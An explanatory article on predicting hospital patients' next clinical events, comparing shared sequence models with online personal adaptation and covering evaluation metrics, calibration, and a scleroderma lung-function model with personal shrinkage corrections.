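# Why one shared sequence model can fail individual patients, and how online personal adaptation tries to fix it

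## Predicting what will happen next to a patient

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's hospital records to estimate the probability of a future event, such as an infection, a fall in blood pressure or a dose of insulin tomorrow. Developers usually train the model once, on the records of thousands of past patients, and hospitals then use it unchanged for every new patient. Online personal adaptation tries to improve predictions for individuals by starting with the same model for everyone and repeatedly adjusting it to each patient's data during their stay. It is a form of test-time adaptation, the machine-learning term for updating a trained model on the data it receives in use.

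A good forecast lets staff examine and treat a patient earlier. According to the review *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, abnormal signs such as a racing heart or low blood pressure can appear several hours before a cardiac arrest, an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a death. If the forecast misses the event, staff lose the chance to act early. A false alarm takes up their attention, may lead to unnecessary treatment, and makes the next alarm easier to ignore. Both errors are common in practice. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters in which a commercial model scored patients for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. At a threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged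 encounters, depending on the health system, involved sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* counts every score separately, which makes the same model look worse, with roughly 24 false alerts for each true one.

### From a chart to an event sequence

A hypothetical patient has pneumonia. On Monday, a nurse gives her an antibiotic, the laboratory measures her blood lactate twice, and she has a chest X-ray. On Tuesday, the antibiotic continues, the laboratory repeats the lactate test, and her breathing gets so bad that the team puts her on a ventilator. On Wednesday, she is still on the antibiotic and the ventilator, has another X-ray, and gets insulin because her blood sugar has risen. These three days can be divided into 24-hour windows, with each event marked 1 in a window if it occurred at least once and 0 if it did not.

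| Event type | Monday (y₁) | Tuesday (y₂) | Wednesday (y₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lactate test | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chest X-ray | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ventilator | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column is a vector, and the columns in order form her event sequence. The task is to forecast the next vector, yₜ₊₁, from all the vectors up to yₜ. On Wednesday night, the forecast consists of five probabilities for Thursday, one per row.

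The conversion turns Monday's two lactate tests into a single 1 and discards both the lactate level and the order of events within the day. In *Personalized Event Prediction for Electronic Health Records*, Lee and Hauskrecht (2023) dropped the measured values on purpose, citing earlier findings that the occurrence of a laboratory test is more informative than its result. Their vectors have 283 entries: 65 medications, 44 procedures, 155 laboratory tests and 19 physiological events. An earlier version of the work, *Neural Clinical Event Sequence Prediction through Personalized Online Adaptive Learning* (Lee and Hauskrecht, 2021), kept a coarse label (high, normal or low) in the input but still predicted only whether an event would occur. So much of what these models predict is what doctors and nurses will do. A 1 in the lactate row means that somebody ordered the test, which is related to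 how sick the patient is but not the same as it.

Both papers use records from MIMIC-III, a public database that Johnson, Pollard and colleagues assembled from the intensive care units of one Boston hospital (*MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, 2016). It covers 38,597 adults and 53,423 adult intensive-care stays between 2001 and 2012, with an average of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements per hospital admission. Researchers get access after taking a course on protecting human subjects and signing a data use agreement, which is a large part of why so much work in this field uses data from one hospital. Half of the intensive-care stays last 2.1 days or less, which is a problem for any method that needs time to learn about a patient. Lee and Hauskrecht kept 5,137 patients with admissions of between 2 and 20 days, and trained on 80% of them. A larger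 successor from the same hospital, MIMIC-IV, has 94,458 intensive-care stays, according to *M3*.

### How a recurrent network makes the forecast

The model that Lee and Hauskrecht start from is a recurrent neural network, which processes the windows in order and carries a running summary from each one to the next. For every window it makes three calculations:

vₜ = W · yₜ

hₜ = GRU(hₜ₋₁, vₜ)

ŷₜ₊₁ = σ(U · hₜ + b)

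The top line is the embedding, which condenses hundreds of entries, mostly 0s, into 64 informative numbers. The matrix W has a column of 64 numbers for each event type, and multiplying it by a vector of 0s and 1s adds up the columns for the events that occurred. Monday's embedding is the sum of the antibiotic, lactate and X-ray columns.

The middle line uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU) to update the hidden state, a list of 512 numbers that summarises the stay so far. The GRU's gates are numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the new window and the old state, that set how much of the old summary is kept and how much new material replaces it. They reduce a problem with simpler recurrent networks, which have trouble learning from distant events because the training signal fades as it passes back through the steps.

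The last line converts the hidden state into one score per event type and applies the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.50, and a score of 2 becomes 0.88. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, since a patient can have an antibiotic and an X-ray on the same day.

At the start of training W, U, b and the numbers inside the GRU are arbitrary, and the forecasts are useless. Training improves them by way of a loss, here the binary cross-entropy. For one event type in one window it is

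e = −[y · ln ŷ + (1 − y) · ln(1 − ŷ)],

where y is what happened (1 or 0) and ŷ is the forecast. Our patient did get insulin on Wednesday. A forecast of 0.8 for it would have cost −ln 0.8, or 0.22, and a forecast of 0.1 would have cost 2.30. She had no lactate test that day, so a forecast of 0.8 for the test would have cost −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Confident mistakes are expensive. The total loss adds these terms over all event types, all windows and all training patients; a three-day stay contributes two forecasts, Tuesday from Monday and Wednesday from the two days before it. Stochastic gradient descent then works through the data in small batches, and at each batch moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

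After training, the parameters stay fixed and are the same for every patient. Forecasts still differ because different histories lead to different hidden states, but the rule that turns a history into a forecast is the same for everyone. If the network has overestimated insulin for one woman five days in a row, those errors don't change its parameters, so any correction has to come through the hidden state. Lee and Hauskrecht argue that parameters fitted to all patients tend to average out individual patterns.

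Most newer models of patient records are transformers, the architecture behind chatbots, rather than recurrent networks. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, trained one on the intensive-care records of 127,332 patients to predict the next entry in the record. To estimate the probability that a patient will start ventilation, for example, the model generates 50 possible futures and calculates the share in which ventilation begins. Over 19 outcomes it reached a mean AUROC of 0.836, against 0.834 for the best of 144 models trained specifically for those outcomes. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the event above a random patient who does not; 0.5 is chance.) Like the recurrent networks, TWICE has one set of parameters for all patients and uses a patient's history only as input.

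### Everyone, similar patients, this patient

A forecast of what will happen to a patient on Thursday can use data from everyone the hospital has treated, from past patients who resemble this one, or from this patient's own last three days.

The network just described is a population model, trained on many patients and using the same parameters for all of them. A subpopulation model relies more on past patients who resemble the current one. Traditionally, researchers group patients by a trait such as age or diagnosis and fit a model to each group. Lee and Hauskrecht instead find the moments in past stays whose hidden states are closest to the current patient's, and continue training a copy of the population model on what happened next in those stays. A self-adapted model is also a copy of the population model, but its extra training uses only the current patient's own past. Online adaptation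 repeats this training as each new window arrives.

Our patient's own record is the most relevant data we have, but by Wednesday night it contains only two day-to-day transitions, and it can't show how she responds to a drug she has never had. The population model was trained on data from thousands of people who received that drug, but most of them were unlike her.

Hospitals also adapt models to groups of patients, which is easy to confuse with personal adaptation because the terms overlap. In the sepsis study by Wong and colleagues, each of the four health systems had the model fine-tuned on its own historical patients before switching it on, but the model still uses the same parameters for every patient in a hospital. Periodic retraining addresses changes over the years. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give the example of fertility treatment, where a European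 drive to transfer fewer embryos and better freezing methods may have made older predictions of success inaccurate. Retraining on recent patients can correct that, but it doesn't help a woman whose course departs from the forecast this afternoon.

### Scoring a forecast

Most events in a hospital record are rare on any given day, so a model can be right nearly all the time by forecasting that nothing will happen. Lee and Hauskrecht therefore report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Recall is the share of actual events that the alarms catch. Suppose a model forecasts who will need a ventilator tomorrow among five patients, two of whom will. Rank them by forecast and move the alarm threshold down one patient at a time:

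| Patient | Forecast | Ventilator? | Recall so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | yes | 1/2 | 1/1 |
| B | 0.70 | no | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 0.60 | yes | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| D | 0.30 | no | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| E | 0.10 | no | 2/2 | 2/5 |

A common way to estimate the area is average precision, which multiplies each increase in recall by the precision at that point and adds the products. The Python function *average_precision_score* in scikit-learn computes it this way. Recall rises by ½ at patient A and again at patient C, so average precision is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔ = 0.83, or 83 on a scale of 0 to 100. It would have been 100 if patient B had been ranked below C.

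Random guessing gets an AUPRC equal to the percentage of cases in which the event occurs. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that this baseline is 50 when half the patients have the event and about 9 when one in eleven does. An AUPRC of 40 is therefore poor for a daily antibiotic but excellent for a rare procedure, and scores from two studies with different event lists are not comparable.

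AUPRC also depends only on the ranking. Dividing all five forecasts by ten leaves it at 83, although patient A, who is about to need a ventilator, now has a stated risk of 9%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues make this point with a cancer model in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), and raise further objections to using AUPRC in medicine. The division destroys calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often events happen. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% will have the event. Calibration matters whenever a fixed threshold triggers treatment. The 2019 article on calibration cites a comparison of two heart-risk models in 2 million British patients. Their AUROCs were almost equal, 0.771 and 0.776, but the model with the higher AUROC overestimated risk. At the usual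 20% threshold, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, while the well-calibrated model selected 110.

Sequence models should be compared with the persistence baseline, which forecasts that the next window will look like the last one. This baseline can be very hard to beat. In *When Copying Is Hard to Beat*, Fracarolli and Riezler (2026) tried to predict 45 daily assessments by physicians in a German surgical intensive care unit, using 29,715 pairs of consecutive days. On the test patients, copying yesterday's answers was right 96.19% of the time, though by construction it caught none of the changes. Their best network improved one summary score by 0.0019 but was less accurate than copying. One pretrained forecaster, after fine-tuning, differed from copying in 2 of 281,952 answers. Some of that stability may come from how the assessments were recorded, since the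 tablet shows physicians their own previous entries, so the 96% shouldn't be assumed to hold for drugs and laboratory tests.

For our patient, copying Tuesday gets only two of Wednesday's five rows right, the antibiotic and the ventilator. A realistic list would add hundreds of event types, most of them at 0 on both days, so copying would look far better but still miss the insulin. Insulin is a new event because she has not had it before in this stay, whereas the X-ray is a repeated event even though she had none on Tuesday. Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, warn that pooling new and repeated events inflates scores, because a model can do well by repeating old diagnoses while failing to predict new ones. This warning is especially relevant to self-adapted models, because their additional training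 consists entirely of days the patient has already had.

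## Why a shared model can be wrong about one patient

The argument for adapting a model to each patient starts with the claim that shared parameters average out individual patterns. Lee and Hauskrecht attribute those patterns to patients' underlying conditions and to the different ways doctors can manage the same condition. Whether a shared model averages out these patterns depends on how much of a patient's history it can use.

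### Two types of patient

Suppose patients come in two unlabelled types, A and B, with half of all patients in each. After a lactate test, a type A patient has another the next day with probability 0.9, and a type B patient does with probability 0.3.

A memoryless model, which uses only today's events, has to give every patient with a test today the same forecast for tomorrow. During training, type A patients push that forecast up towards 0.9, type B patients push it down towards 0.3, and the loss is lowest at 0.6. This is averaging in the literal sense, and 0.6 is wrong for everybody. For type A, the expected log loss (the binary cross-entropy, averaged over what might happen tomorrow) is

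−(0.9 · ln 0.6 + 0.1 · ln 0.4) = 0.55,

compared with 0.33 for a forecast of 0.9. For type B it is 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a forecast of 0.3. Even the right probability has a loss above zero, because tomorrow remains uncertain.

A model with a memory can use a patient's earlier tests to adjust its forecast, even with one set of parameters for everyone. Suppose a patient is tested every day from Monday to Thursday. Type A patients have three repeats in a row with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and type B patients with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. The types are equally common, so the probability that this patient is type A is 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.027) = 0.96. The probability of a test on Friday is therefore 0.96 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.88. Another patient, who had no repeat after her first test, is probably type B. After her next test, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.38 that she is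 tested again the following day.

The same parameters give the two patients very different forecasts, and both forecasts are sensible. So sharing parameters does not by itself prevent personal prediction. The memoryless model failed because it discarded the evidence of each patient's type.

### Inferring the type from the history

Nobody programs this calculation into a recurrent network, but training can produce something close to it. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why. They consider a network that trains on many sequences, each from a source with its own hidden character θ, which in the example is the patient's type. The network never receives θ. It only has to predict the next item, with log loss as the penalty. The forecast with the lowest average loss is

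P(next | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) · P(next | θ, past),

which is the lactate calculation in general form: work out how probable each type is given the history, then average the types' forecasts with those weights. A network that gets its loss as low as possible must therefore be inferring the type, at least implicitly. It does so in its hidden state, while its parameters stay fixed.

In their demonstration, the researchers trained a recurrent network with 20 units on 100,000 sequences of ten coin tosses, each from a coin with its own unknown bias. The ideal forecast for heads is (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2), so the network needs to remember only those two counts. When the researchers plotted its internal states, they found nearly the same grid that the counts would form, with heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads leading to the same point. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal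 agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) later reported a similar match, in behaviour and internal structure, on a range of prediction tasks and bandit tasks (repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs).

Lee and Hauskrecht train their population model in much the same way, with patients in place of coins, so in principle it already adapts to each patient through its hidden state. But it may fall short of the ideal solution. Ortega and colleagues assume that the network can represent that solution and that training finds it, which they admit is a very strong assumption. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) leaves open whether networks approach the ideal or mostly operate some way short of it. The intensive-care network also had about 4,100 training patients and 283 event types, while the coin network had 100,000 sequences to learn about one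 tendency.

### When the patient's type is rare

Even an ideal network would do badly for some patients. If the same two types existed but only 1% of patients were type A, the odds that a patient is type A would start at 1 to 99. Each repeat would still triple those odds, because 0.9 is three times 0.3.

| Repeats in a row | Ideal forecast if 50% are type A | Ideal forecast if 1% are type A |
|---|---|---|
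| 0 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

After three repeats, the forecast is 0.43, less than half the true probability for a type A patient. It rises above 0.8 only after six repeats, which require seven days in the unit, and most intensive-care stays are shorter than that.

To see why 0.43 is nevertheless correct, suppose 100,000 patients have just had a first test. Of these, 729 of the 1,000 type A patients and 2,673 of the 99,000 type B patients will have three repeats. These 3,402 patients have identical records, and about 1,458 of them, or 43%, will have the test again the next day. The forecast is therefore calibrated for the group, but the expected loss for the 729 type A patients is 0.82, compared with 0.33 if the forecast had been 0.9.

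An adapted model would rely more on the patient's own three days. Suppose it raises the forecast from 0.43 to 0.8, the value the coin formula gives after three heads in three tosses. The loss falls from 0.82 to 0.36 for type A patients, but it rises from 0.65 to 1.19 for the 2,673 type B patients, whose three days were due to chance. The average loss over all 3,402 patients rises from 0.68 to 1.02. A forecast of 0.43 gives the lowest average loss because nothing in the records separates the two types. Adaptation could therefore reduce error for the rare type A patients only by increasing it for the more common type B patients.

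A hospital might want that trade if missing the event harms a patient far more than a false alarm does. But the hospital can make it without a personal model by setting the alarm threshold at 0.4, which flags all 3,402 patients and keeps the stated probabilities calibrated. Ortega and colleagues also mention changing the mix of sources during training according to how well the network does on each. A network trained on equal numbers of A and B would forecast 0.88 after three repeats, and would be badly overconfident on a ward where type A is 1%.

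### One rule for everyone, or one for each

People who forecast sales, electricity use or tourist arrivals can fit a separate model to each series of numbers (the local approach) or a single model to all the series together (the global approach). Local fitting used to be the safe option for series that had little in common. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2020) shows that global models are less restrictive than they look.

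Their first result is that one global function can reproduce the forecasts of any set of local models, however different the series are. A local method must return the same forecast whenever it gets the same series, so a list pairing every series with its local forecast is already a single function that covers them all. This argument works only if the global function takes the whole series as input. If two series match over the last five days but differed before that, local models can give them different forecasts, while a global model that uses only the last five days can't. The result also fails if the model doesn't use the series' own past. Sales of ice cream and umbrellas both depend on temperature, but in different ways, so no single function of temperature alone can predict both.

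The proof covers a fixed collection of series, whereas a hospital has to forecast for new patients. But a similar argument applies to self-adaptation, which starts from the population model, takes gradient steps on the patient's past, and then forecasts. This is a fixed procedure for turning a history into a forecast, so if it involves no randomness, a single function of the history gives exactly the same forecasts without updating anything. Self-adaptation can therefore produce forecasts that a particular shared model failed to learn, but not ones that are out of reach for every shared model.

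Their second result concerns how far errors on new data can exceed errors on the training data. With K independent series, N effective observations in each, and errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap for a global method is, with probability at least 1 − δ, below

√[(ln |J| + ln(2/δ)) / 2NK],

where |J| is the number of functions the method can choose from. For local methods the term ln |J| becomes a sum of K terms, one for each series, so the extra data from more patients brings no relief. Some invented numbers show the scale. Take 4,000 patients with five effective observations each, and δ = 0.05. If every patient gets her own pick from 1,000 functions, the bound on the gap is 0.83, which is nearly useless on a scale that ends at 1. A single global pick from the same 1,000 functions has a bound of 0.016. Even a global method with 10¹⁰⁰ functions to choose from has a bound of only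 0.08.

These are worst-case bounds on the average error over all patients, and a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. Montero-Manso and Hyndman note that for a single series, the local method has the better bound when both methods have the same functions available, because it can pick the function that suits that series while the global method has to compromise. In this form, the complaint about averaging is true. Self-adaptation lies between the two approaches. It starts from the global solution and moves a limited distance from it, so it can reach far fewer functions than a model that learns from one patient alone.

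Their experiments fit the theory fairly well. On 617 monthly series from an old forecasting competition, a single linear model with 25 parameters beat the standard local methods, one of which needed about 1,600 parameters to cover the same data. In several competition data sets, local models fitted the past better than global ones but lost more of that accuracy on new data. The hardest case for a shared model was M4, a mixture of 100,000 series from unrelated fields, recorded at intervals from hourly to yearly. With only 12 past values, a global neural network had an error of 0.815, compared with 0.762 for the best local method. When the researchers also gave the network the recording interval and other summary features of each series, its error fell to 0.760, which showed that it hadn't had enough information about the kind of series it was forecasting.

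In another experiment, Montero-Manso and Hyndman split the monthly M4 series into ten random groups and fitted a linear model to each. Accuracy improved because of the added flexibility, although the series within a group were no more alike than before. A subpopulation model for "similar patients" could beat the population model for the same reason, so a fair test should also include a model fitted to a random group of patients.

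### What holds for the group and what holds for the person

Psychologists discuss a related problem called group-to-individual generalisability, the question of whether a relationship found across people also holds within each of them. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) give the example of typing in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up. Similarly, hospital patients on large doses of painkillers are often in more pain than patients on small doses, although a larger dose should reduce each patient's pain.

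Fisher and colleagues took six data sets with repeated measurements and calculated each correlation in two ways, across people at one moment and across moments for one person. In one data set, 78 people answered questions about their mood four times a day for 30 days. The correlation between fear and avoiding activities averaged 0.46 across people and 0.23 within people, with wide variation between individuals. *Person, Population, Mechanism* notes that, at the extreme, a few people had a negative correlation, so they were more likely to approach a situation when they felt afraid.

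The average correlation within people was often close to the correlation across people. In the one physiological data set, for example, the correlation between heart rate and its variation with breathing averaged −0.35 within people and −0.39 across them. But in all nine comparisons, the within-person correlations were two to four times as spread out as those across people.

That factor probably exaggerates the problem. Every cross-section contains largely the same people at a different moment, so we would expect the cross-sections to be similar. A better comparison is with the variation expected from chance. With around 130 reports per person, sampling error alone would give the within-person correlations between fear and avoidance a standard deviation of roughly 0.08. The actual figure was 0.23, and it was still 0.21 after the researchers removed the dependence between successive reports,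 so these people differed a lot. But five of the six data sets are mood surveys, which don't measure how much intensive-care patients differ in their lactate tests.

Fisher and colleagues hold that group findings carry over to individuals only if the process is ergodic, meaning that it works the same way in everyone and stays stable over time. Hardly anything in medicine would meet that condition. Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, reply that it is too strict, because group findings can also carry over once the analysis accounts for whatever makes people differ or change. A shared sequence model already does some of this, because it learns from day-to-day changes within each stay and takes the patient's history as input. With a week of pain scores, it could separate a patient's usual level of pain from the effect of today's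 dose, but with today's dose alone it would confuse the two, as in the typing example.

### Where the differences come from

Types A and B stand in for several real differences between patients, and a patient's history reveals some of them much better than others.

Differences in disease are the easiest for a shared model to handle. A woman with diabetes as well as pneumonia soon has insulin and frequent glucose tests in her record, and a network with memory can use them. Comorbidities (additional diseases) make this harder because there are so many possible combinations. Even when each disease is common, a particular combination of four can appear in only a handful of training patients, who are then in the same position as type A at 1%.

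Treatment policy is a less obvious cause. Staff decide on most of these events, so A and B could be the same patient under two doctors, one who orders a lactate test every morning and one who stops after the first normal result. The patient's history will show which policy is in force, but not that a different doctor takes over tomorrow. A model that has adapted closely to the first doctor's habits will then be wrong with more confidence.

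A shared model can also miss traits that nobody measured, or that were lost in the conversion to 0s and 1s. *Cross-Sample Augmented Test-Time Adaptation for Personalized Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes blood pressure during surgery as depending on both the recorded signals and a hidden part, made up of unmeasured patient factors and subtle shifts in the signals. A model that learns only from the recorded part has to average over the hidden one. The paper proposes inferring the hidden part from the patient's recent past, as the formula from Ortega and colleagues does with θ. Neither a hidden state nor a parameter update can recover a trait that leaves no trace in the past.

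The remaining two causes lie in the training data and the network. Long stays are scarce. Lee and Hauskrecht report that only about 12% of their test patients stayed beyond 13 days, and conclude that the population model leans towards the course of shorter stays. The 12% is probably rough, because the patient counts in their chart are all multiples of 128, apparently a by-product of processing patients in batches. They infer the bias from the counts and do not test it separately, but it is plausible. Ortega and colleagues warn that a network's behaviour on sequences longer than those it was trained on depends on how well it happens to generalise, and a network with few examples of day 15 is in a similar position. Earlier admissions could lengthen a patient's history, but most patients don't have any. *MiGHT-EHR* (2026) reports two or more visits for 16.2% of patients in MIMIC-III and five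 or more for 1.1%. In MIMIC-IV the shares are 44.8% and 11.1%.

Lee and Hauskrecht stress limited capacity most. They think recurrent networks have trouble representing so many different patient courses, and the hidden state must hold everything about a patient that matters for hundreds of forecasts. But the evidence that capacity is the main limit is thin. *Prediction of Clinical Complication Onset using Neural Point Processes* (2025) compared several different architectures for predicting complications and found that their performance levelled off at a similar point. If capacity were the main limit, one would expect the more sophisticated designs to perform better. The paper instead points to the coarse input, which recorded little more than that an event had happened, and recommends adding demographics and measured values, which a personal update doesn't supply either.

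### When updating the parameters can help

Updating the shared model's parameters can lower the average loss only if the model makes less than ideal use of the history, or if the patients on the ward come from a different mix than those in training. The more likely problem is that the network underuses the history, because it has too little memory or was trained on too few patients or too few long stays. A few gradient steps on data from the patient's own stay can then recover a pattern that was already in the input. A better shared model might recover it too, and the long-history models described later in this report are designed to do so.

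A shared model can also be wrong when the mix of patients changes. Suppose a network trained where type A was 1% of patients moves to a ward in a second hospital, where it is 50%. After three repeats, the network still forecasts 0.43, but the test now recurs 88% of the time. The adapted forecast of 0.8, which was a mistake in the first hospital, cuts the average loss in the second from 0.81 to 0.39. The patient may also be of a type missing from the training data. A model that can only mix 0.3 and 0.9 will never forecast below 0.3, even for a woman who has been on the ward for a month and whose tests almost never repeat. Changing the model's parameters can lower the forecast to match her actual rate.

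Adaptation also requires the patient's past to contain the relevant evidence. Li and colleagues report that low blood pressure makes up 12.6% of the samples in their surgical data, and that most patients have it for less than a tenth of the operation. They describe how a model that adapts to a long stable stretch learns to predict more stability and misses the sudden drop. New events in intensive care pose the same difficulty.

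Personal adaptation also depends on the patient's pattern lasting. Lee and Hauskrecht acknowledge that a sudden complication such as sepsis can change a patient faster than an adapted model can follow, so they keep the population model available. Updates should be smaller when there are fewer days of data, because a model with many free parameters can fit three days perfectly and still predict the fourth badly.

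Before building a system that adapts to each patient, a hospital can check whether the shared model's forecasts need correcting. It can group past patients by their recent history, for example everyone with three repeats of a test in a row, and compare the model's forecasts with what happened next. If the model forecast a 43% chance that the test would recur and it recurred in 43% of the group, an update can't learn anything more from that history. If the test recurred in 70%, the forecast was too low and needs correcting.

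## Lung function and blood tests: a population trend plus a personal correction

If a shared model keeps forecasting too high for one patient, the simplest fix is to subtract a correction from her forecasts. Choosing the size of the correction is hard because a few bad forecasts may come from a lasting difference between her and other patients, a passing illness or chance. Two early systems addressed this for continuous measurements, one for lung function over many years and one for blood tests during a hospital stay. Both leave the shared model unchanged and add an explicit personal term.

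### Lung function in scleroderma

Scleroderma is an autoimmune disease that scars the skin and internal organs, and lung disease is the leading cause of death among people who have it. Doctors follow the lungs with PFVC, the volume of air a patient can force out after a deep breath, as a percentage of the volume expected in a similar healthy person. Some patients decline quickly, some decline and then stabilise, and some recover. Schulam and Saria (2016), in *A Framework for Individualizing Predictions of Disease Trajectories by Exploiting Multi-Resolution Structure*, model a patient's PFVC at time t as a sum of four terms plus measurement noise:

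y(t) = λ · x + s_z(t) + (b₀ + b₁t) + f(t) + ε

The population term, λ · x, shifts the forecast up or down according to four facts from the first visit: the patient's sex, whether the patient is African American, and whether each of two antibodies linked to lung disease in scleroderma is present. The subtype term, s_z(t), is one of nine typical curves covering 25 years. The model has to infer a patient's subtype, z, because it isn't observed. The individual term, b₀ + b₁t, raises or lowers that curve and tilts it. A chronic smoker, for example, may have worse lung function throughout than others with the same subtype.

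The short-term component, f(t), covers temporary deviations, such as when an infection makes breathing harder. These matter in practice because patients who meet the criteria for a significant decline at one visit may not meet them at the next, according to *Lung function and skin fibrosis changes as predictors of survival*. Schulam and Saria model f as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves. In their model, deviations close together in time resemble each other, and those far apart are nearly unrelated.

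The model learns λ, the nine curves and the link between baseline characteristics and subtype from the training patients. Schulam and Saria set the typical size of the individual and short-term terms from medical knowledge. These all stay fixed when a new patient arrives, and her measurements change only the estimates of her own z, b₀, b₁ and f. The model first uses her measurements to update the probability of each subtype, as in the earlier example with types A and B. It then subtracts the population and subtype terms and divides what remains between lasting and temporary deviations. After a year, the model gave one 50-year-old woman a 57% probability of a stable course. When her PFVC dipped suddenly in the second year, the model moved 21% of the probability to a rapidly declining curve.

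### How far to trust a few measurements

The settings in the lung model show how this division works. They give b₀ a variance of 16, f a variance of 36 and ε a variance of 1, so a patient's lasting level typically differs from her subtype's curve by about 4 points and her temporary deviations are about 6 points. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose we know her subtype, ignore the slope b₁, and space her visits so far apart that the temporary deviations are unrelated. If n measurements lie r̄ points from the curve on average, the best estimate of her lasting difference is

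b̂₀ = [16n / (16n + 37)] · r̄,

where 37 is the variance of the temporary deviation and the noise together. For a patient who averages 10 points below the curve, the correction grows as follows:

| Measurements | Weight on her own average | Lasting correction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | −3.0 |
| 2 | 0.46 | −4.6 |
| 4 | 0.63 | −6.3 |
| 8 | 0.78 | −7.8 |
| 20 | 0.90 | −9.0 |

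Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the estimate towards zero, the value for a typical patient of her subtype. It is a form of partial pooling, which falls between using the same curve for everybody (complete pooling, a weight of 0) and relying on each patient's data alone (no pooling, a weight of 1).

Shrinkage estimates a patient's lasting level more accurately than either ignoring the measurements or using them unshrunk. After one measurement, the expected squared error is 11.2 with shrinkage, 16 with no correction, and 37 with the unshrunk measurement. The raw average becomes better than no correction only with the third measurement, and shrinkage is still more accurate at that point.

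Frequent measurements help less than the table suggests because their temporary deviations are correlated. If the second visit comes a year after the first, the correlation is still 0.61, and the weight rises only from 0.30 to 0.35. If it comes the next day, the weight barely changes.

Almost all of the deviation that b₀ doesn't absorb goes to f. After a single measurement 10 points below the curve, the model assigns 3.0 points to a lasting difference (b₀) and 6.8 to a temporary one (f). Its forecast is therefore 7.1 points below the curve for the following year, but only 3.6 points below for five years later.

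These weights are correct only if the variances used to calculate them are correct. If lasting differences between patients were typically 8 points instead of 4, the weight after one measurement should be 0.63, and the model would correct its predictions too slowly.

### Errors in the lung forecasts

Schulam and Saria tested the model on 672 patients from the scleroderma registry at Johns Hopkins, with 4,992 PFVC measurements, about seven per patient. All had come to the clinic within two years of their first symptom, and none had had a lung transplant. They compared the model with three others. The first, a regression on baseline characteristics alone, was wrong by 12 to 13 points on average at every horizon. The second, stronger model added a Gaussian process to that regression, with the same individual and short-term variation as the full model but no subtypes. The third kept the subtypes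 and removed the individual term. The table gives the mean absolute error in PFVC points, measured against a smoothed version of each patient's observed course.

| Data used | Years forecast | Regression + Gaussian process | Full model | Without individual term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1–2 | 5.49 | 5.26 | 6.17 |
| 1 year | 2–4 | 7.70 | 7.04 | 7.12 |
| 1 year | 4–8 | 9.67 | 10.17 | 9.38 |
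| 1 year | 8–25 | 10.71 | 12.12 | 12.85 |
| 2 years | 2–4 | 5.88 | 5.48 | 6.00 |
| 2 years | 4–8 | 8.65 | 7.95 | 8.12 |
| 2 years | 8–25 | 10.02 | 9.53 | 11.39 |
| 4 years | 4–8 | 6.00 | 5.14 | 5.75 |
| 4 years | 8–25 | 8.88 | 7.58 | 9.16 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the patient's own measurements in any form. After one year of data, the Gaussian process cuts the error for the following year from 12.78 to 5.49, and adding subtypes lowers it only to 5.26. Subtypes help more with four years of data, when the full model's errors are about 14% below those of the Gaussian process at both remaining horizons.

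With one year of data, however, the full model is worse than the Gaussian process beyond year four, and worse than the version without the individual term between years four and eight. This may be because a year of measurements shows a patient's level but little about its trend. The individual term can account for an unusual level under any subtype, which leaves less evidence for choosing between the curves. The evaluation then used only the most likely subtype, on the grounds that clinicians find this easier to interpret, so a wrong choice affected the whole forecast.

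The individual term can also correct the direction of a forecast. One patient, a 60-year-old man, started with low PFVC and later recovered. Without the individual term, the model couldn't move its curves to fit him, so it gave more weight to those that already passed near his level, even if they went the wrong way. It didn't give the recovering subtype a high probability until after the second year. The full model could lower the recovering curve to meet his first measurements, and it identified the right course from one year of data.

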